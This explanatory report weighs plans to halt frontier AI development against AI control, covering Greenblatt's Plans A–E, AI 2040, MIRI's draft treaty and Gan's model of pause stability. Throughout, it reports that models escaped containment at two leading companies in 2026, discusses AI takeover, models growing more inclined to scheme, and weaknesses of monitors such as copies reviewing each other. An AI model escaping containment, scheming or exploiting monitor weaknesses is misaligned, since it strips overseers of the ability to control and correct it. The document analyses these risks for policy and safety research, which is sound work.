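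The midterm elections in November improved the prospects for some kind of AI law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, which he thinks an AI bill could probably get. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House, so even with every Democrat in favor, a bill would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin regards AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the voters' backlash, so the incidents may have contributed to the result, but the economy and much else did too.

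The companies now wanted the government to have more power over them. In November, Amodei proposed that the government be able to stop the development of any model too powerful to contain easily, and that Congress make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued the same day for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and OpenAI has also proposed safety cases before training. Under Amodei's proposal, a failed control evaluation could trigger a halt because it would show that a model was hard to contain, but a company could also cite a successful one as a reason to continue.

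Wiblin expects more agreement on modest measures. He sees signs that large majorities in both parties might support protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and requiring the companies to report incidents to Congress. If Congress had required such reports in 2026, it could have learned of OpenAI's warning signs in May, two months before Hugging Face discovered the attack.

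## Plans that combine control with a halt

In 2026, companies and governments mostly dealt with AI incidents after they happened, but some researchers had planned further ahead. Several of their plans need both control and a halt. The halt provides time, and control lets people use untrusted AIs for research during that time. The planners disagree most about how capable AI should be when development stops.

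### Greenblatt's plans

Safety researchers might get ten years to work on misalignment or almost no time, depending on how worried governments and companies are. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts these possibilities by political will and adds a Plan E for a world that makes almost no effort. The table gives his terms for each plan and what they imply for control.

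| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What control would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Keep AIs safe to use throughout a slow, careful build-up |
| B | The United States government | 1 to 3 years | Much the same, with less time to fix mistakes |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Contain AIs while they do a rushed burst of safety research |
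| D | A small team inside an unwilling company | Little time and little computing power | Provide safeguards cheap enough for the company to accept |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Very little until political will increases |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. On those figures, a campaign that shifted one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would cut the overall risk by about 0.7 points. He still thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, given how likely each situation is. His recommendation therefore relies more on the staff and leaders of AI companies than on a campaign for a treaty.

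Redwood Research designed some of its control work with Plan D in mind. *Ten people on the inside* says that an important motivation for the research is the need for safety techniques that work on a low budget. A small team inside an unwilling company can't stop training, so it would need them whether or not anyone outside was campaigning for a halt.

Plan C includes a company pause, and Greenblatt and a colleague have since worked the plan out in more detail. The leading company keeps building until its AIs are capable enough to take over managing safety research if they were also aligned. It then pauses for most of its lead to try to make those AIs trustworthy. The two researchers accept some risk of losing control before that point because an earlier pause would use up months that they think would be more useful later, when AIs can do more of the work. They present the plan as a good use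 of limited time, but still consider takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome.

They also want controlled AIs to help bring about a halt. The AIs could design ways to verify a treaty, look for secret projects and show governments the dangers of AI. This might let a company with a lead of a few months create the conditions for Plan A or B, but its AIs would first have to be capable enough to do the work and safe enough to use for it.

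### AI 2040 and its late halt

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* turns Plan A into a year-by-year story. The group released it in July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026) as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They stop new training while they negotiate and declare their computing power. Training then resumes under a capability limit that both countries raise together, and frontier companies must reveal their algorithms. The two countries pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040.

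This plan is very different from the halt that MIRI wants. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's head, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." According to the interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

In Plan A, control matters most after 2035, when the AIs would match the best human experts and nobody would be sure they were aligned. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) that the safety case "hinges on control". The AIs would work in guarded data centres, AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them, and people would keep testing the defences. Copies of one model make poor reviewers of each other. Monitors from rival developers partly solve this problem, although models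 trained in similar ways might still share faults.

People would first use whatever work they could safely get from these AIs to make the AIs trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research. They could then put an enormous amount of AI labour into aligning superintelligence. Alexander accepts that none of the control measures would contain a superintelligence, and says this is why the plan delays building one. Once people had AIs that they fully trusted, he would let those AIs work on the remaining problems until 2100 if they said they needed that long.

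The timing of this halt depends on how capable AIs can become before control stops working. The plan assumes that companies can make strong control-based safety cases for AIs up to about the level of top experts, and that people can then solve alignment within a couple of years. In an online discussion of the plan, one of its authors conceded that if companies can't make those safety cases, the world would have to pause earlier, at whatever level is low enough for control to work. The author also said the pause would have to last longer if people can't solve alignment in that time.

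Control research could justify a later halt, if better control allowed more capable AIs to help with alignment, or an earlier one, if it showed that control fails sooner. A critic in the same discussion thought that control had probably stopped being workable when companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If the critic is right, the author's rule would require a halt now. The escapes of 2026 don't settle this. Models that had not reached the plan's level escaped containment at two leading companies, but those companies were racing, and Plan A assumes that a treaty has removed much of the pressure to hurry.

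Plan A also needs four things to go right: the two countries must sign, inspections must work, control must hold, and people must solve alignment before the deal collapses. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that Google's safety plan depends on and warns that a plan can be unlikely to succeed even if each of its conditions is probably true. If Plan A's four conditions each had an independent 90% chance, the chance of all four holding would be about 66%. The option of pausing earlier makes the plan less fragile, because a failure of control would reduce its benefits without ruining it. This works only if people notice that control is failing before an AI exploits the failure.

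### Why its authors would not stop completely

*AI 2040* also takes seriously a Plan S, in which the world stops making frontier AI more capable altogether. One co-author told a critic that it "might even be better than Plan A". *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the authors' test for choosing between the two plans. People should prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to last and think more capable AIs would add little to safety or too much to the danger. They should prefer Plan A if they expect the deal to be unstable and the more capable AIs to be helpful and safe.

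The authors lean towards Plan A mainly because they expect any deal to weaken or collapse over time. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before they lapsed, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. One of the plan's authors guesses that a deal on AI would have a 35–40% risk of dissolving or losing much of its force within five years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the chance would rise to about 60% within ten years and more than 90% within thirty. If the deal failed after three years, Plan A would have allowed three years of safety research done with improving AIs, while Plan S would have given researchers the same time but much less help from AIs.

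That yearly risk might fall over time, because a country that had gone a decade without new frontier AI might find it easier to continue the halt, as countries have with human cloning. Supporters of Plan S also say its rule is simpler to follow, since nobody trains a new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it is a good idea. Plan A requires regulators to keep judging which AIs are safe while companies keep building them.

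One commenter on *AI 2040* described how that might go wrong. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use, and the Indian regulator approves it. Academics suspect the AI has also become smarter, and they write to an American regulator with 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worried about an underwater data centre harming fish. By the time the two regulators have talked, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique. A month later, a test suggests models are becoming more inclined to scheme, but the president is busy with a war. The plan fails in this story because officials act too slowly, not because a clever AI beats a safeguard, and better control techniques would not make the officials faster.

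The same commenter suggested that governments destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. Rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, so governments would have time to restore the deal if it failed. One of the plan's authors replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips would have a much bigger advantage after the destruction. Control research would then be useful only for whatever AI systems people kept running.

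### Halts that depend on evidence

The late halt in *AI 2040* is partly conditional, since its starting point depends on how far control works and its end depends on progress in alignment. In other schemes, test results trigger the halt. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, proposed coordinated pausing. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model failed would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause similar work too. All would resume once adequate safeguards were in place. The scheme could rely on public pressure, contracts between developers or law.

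A halt of this kind could be imposed and lifted many times. Control would affect how long each halt lasted, because safeguards that make a dangerous model acceptable to use are also grounds for lifting the halt. OpenAI did much the same on its own when it paused in September 2026. A coordinated scheme would stop rivals from gaining while one company repaired its safeguards, but someone other than the companies would still have to decide when the repairs were good enough.

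OpenAI has proposed safety cases before training. If a law made them compulsory, each developer would have to halt until it successfully argued that its planned training run was safe. For AIs around human level, much of that argument would probably rely on control.

Control research can therefore help to end a halt as well as to start one. How much it helps to end one depends on the conditions for lifting it. The Future of Life Institute's statement asks for consensus that superintelligence can be built "safely and controllably", and a company could cite good results from control evaluations as progress towards that consensus. This would be misleading, because a safeguard that contains an AI of roughly human ability is not evidence that anyone could contain a superintelligence. The same results could reasonably justify lifting a halt on human-level systems, if governments had stopped those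 too.

MIRI's conditions for ending a halt give control much less influence. Besides progress in alignment, Scher and colleagues suggest strong protections against misuse and a single, cautious development project under global monitoring. Control researchers could contribute to the monitoring, but showing that misaligned AIs were well contained would not be enough to end the halt.

Control researchers can also argue against letting companies proceed. In November 2026, Redwood Research argued that Google's safety reports on its Gemini 4 models, which described severe harm as "highly unlikely", did not demonstrate a low risk of losing control. The next day, Redwood proposed how to define work on capabilities so that laws or voluntary agreements could limit the computing power companies use for it. Both pieces use knowledge from control research to support restraint. A regulator judging safety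 cases would also need this kind of work, since companies have an incentive to present their own evidence favourably.

People who prefer conditional halts say that a later stop gives safety researchers better models to study. One opponent of an immediate pause compares it to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on and relied on theory and small-scale tests. The comparison is weaker now because researchers would begin a halt with today's models, which have already misbehaved in ways that no one has explained.

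In *Debate series*, an online debate about whether to push for a pause, a commenter who had written on the subject with someone from PauseAI argued that pushing for a pause and relying on tests differ less than they seem to. If tests find a dangerous model, the commenter argued, governments will need a pause anyway, so the choice is mostly about timing. But the commenter compared relying on tests to walking to the edge of a cliff "in thick mist" and stopping at the last moment.

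### The case for stopping early

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues answer the question "Why not wait and pause later?" by arguing that the field cannot reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities, so governments should set conservative limits rather than risk catastrophe by overshooting. Governments can raise a limit that proves lower than necessary, with people losing some benefits in the meantime, but they may not get the chance to lower one that is too high.

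A conditional halt needs highly reliable tests. Suppose that one of the next ten generations of models will be able to take over, but nobody knows which. Before building each generation, developers run tests that would detect the danger 80% of the time. If they continue until a test detects danger, they have a one-in-five chance of building the dangerous model, even with no false alarms, whereas if they stop today they will not build it. More frequent tests would help only if they did not all miss the same thing.

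Control would provide some protection if the tests failed. But developers choose their control measures partly by estimating what a model can do, and if the tests had led them to underestimate it, the safeguards could fail for the same reason. This is probably the most serious difficulty for anyone who hopes control will make a late halt safe, and it would remain even if every company followed the rules honestly.

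A halt would also be harder to enforce if it began after a dangerous AI existed. MIRI's draft focuses on training because training needs large concentrations of chips, which inspectors can look for. If merely running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive measures. If the model could automate AI research, it could also find more efficient methods that made up for limits on hardware. And if it could run on a few chips, a stolen copy might be enough to defeat the halt.

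Delay also makes inspection harder because more chips would be in more places, and governments that had recognised AI's military value might have built secret facilities. Algorithms could also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about seven, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could make a treaty's limits obsolete with little warning. An early halt that restricted research would make this less likely, whereas a late one would have to work despite any discoveries made in the meantime.

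The margin for error would also be smaller. On the default trajectory in *AI 2040*, only two months separate AI that outperforms top experts from superintelligence. A halt at that level would leave the world very close to the superintelligence it was meant to prevent. If a country abandoned the deal and resumed development with its full computing power, others might have only weeks to react. One critic of Plan A adds that moving closer to dangerous capabilities would give up a natural place to stop. A rule against training anything more capable than today's models is easier to agree on and defend than a limit set at some higher level of capability.

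MIRI also thinks the halt should be able to last a long time, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Its drafters concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough. An agreement designed to last decades can end early if alignment proves easier than they expect, while a five-year agreement may be difficult to extend.

If governments were ready to agree on an early halt, these arguments would give them good reason to do so. The arguments for waiting are mostly that governments may refuse until the danger is more obvious, and that a deal may not last long enough for human researchers to solve alignment without help from better AIs. Someone could accept everything MIRI says about overshooting and still prepare for a late halt because they doubt an early one will happen. Preparing for a late halt becomes harmful if it persuades governments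 that they can safely wait.

### How growing compute shortens a halt

Even a halt that both sides want may become harder to maintain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. The longer the pause lasts, the more computing power a country has if it secretly resumes, and the faster it catches up. The other country then has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

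In Gan's main example, the lagging country is six months behind. At first it would need 12 months to catch up with a rival that had stopped, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. Its computing power doubles every six months, which doubles its research capacity every year. After 12 months of the pause, catching up would take 8.6 months, and after 24 months it would take 5.7.

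Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating unattractive and cheap enough for both countries to accept. Gan writes *m* for the rate at which monitoring would discover a secret programme, *w* for the time available to respond, and ξ for how tempting it is to cheat. Deterrence requires

m ≥ ξ / w

If *G* is what a country gains from cooperation and η is the cost of each unit of monitoring, the country will pay for monitoring only up to

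m ≤ G / η

An agreement can therefore hold only while *w* is at least ξη/*G*. With Gan's values of 0.383 for ξ, 27 for η and 1.5 for *G*, the minimum workable response time is 6.9 months. The time available falls below this after 18.9 months, but the pause in *AI 2040* would last five years.

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold for 31.8 months instead of 18.9, but if it cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible even on the first day. A verified commitment by both countries to do safety research would extend the original 18.9 months to 25.5, because it would make cooperation more valuable and cheating less so. Control research could count towards that commitment if it made the paused AIs safer. Time would run out sooner if the countries were closely matched. With as many chips as the leader, a country six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of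 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the model's values for survival and strategic control. The result also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive, which it need not be in the main example. If the trailing country cheats from the start of a three-year pause, it passes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the level of top experts first after it restarts.

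In the model, the cheating country can also secretly continue its normal programme with all the new chips it would ordinarily have. Inspections are supposed to prevent this. Alexander reports an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. If a cheating country could use only the hidden 1.5% and could not add to them, its catch-up time under Gan's equations would be about 33 months and would not shrink as the pause went on. However, the 98.5% estimate comes from the people who proposed the plan, which nobody has tried. The calculation also assumes that the hidden project gets no help from better algorithms. Tracking new chips may therefore matter more to the stability of a halt than the exact date on which the halt begins.

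An early halt would also become riskier over time if countries kept adding chips to their programmes, but a late halt would start with many more of them. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this criticism of *AI 2040*, in which total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The extra chips could help make AI safer, but if the deal broke down they would also make an uncontrolled burst of AI progress much faster. The plan's remedy is to place the new data centres where a rival could easily threaten them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Each country would then expect to lose its chips if it abandoned the deal. This might work, but it depends on governments destroying or surrendering extremely valuable property during a crisis.

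Plan A relies on both control and a halt, but they need different amounts of computing power. Controlled AIs need a great deal of it to do the alignment research that justifies keeping them, while a halt is easier to keep stable when there is less. Governments could limit the number of chips and accept slower research, which would suit people who doubt that AIs will help much with alignment.

### What control researchers could do under MIRI's draft

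MIRI's draft treaty would stop the most ambitious uses of control but allow much of the research. Its research ban is meant to be as narrow as possible, and covers work that advances towards superintelligence or endangers the treaty's verification methods. Testing safeguards on an existing model does neither, and people could keep using existing models. Researchers could therefore continue to run control evaluations on them, provided that any large set of chips was in a monitored facility.

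Control researchers could also train small models to act as monitors. If a training run was large enough to need approval, inspectors would check that it used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method could be a sign of banned research. A control researcher with a new way to train a monitor might therefore have to get the method approved first, or test it on a very small model.

During a halt, researchers could test control on the models that already existed, but could only estimate how well it would work on more capable ones, because they could not train such models. Regulators could also treat research on getting more useful work out of untrusted AIs as research they had banned, if it made general-purpose AI more capable. Monitoring and containment would be much easier to defend, since they restrict what a model can do.

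The halt would reduce the need for control but not remove it. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues described the continued use of existing AI as safe, but the incidents of 2026 make that harder to assume. If a halt began now, governments would have to decide which existing models were too dangerous to run without controls. Control researchers are among the few people who could tell them whether the safeguards on those models work.
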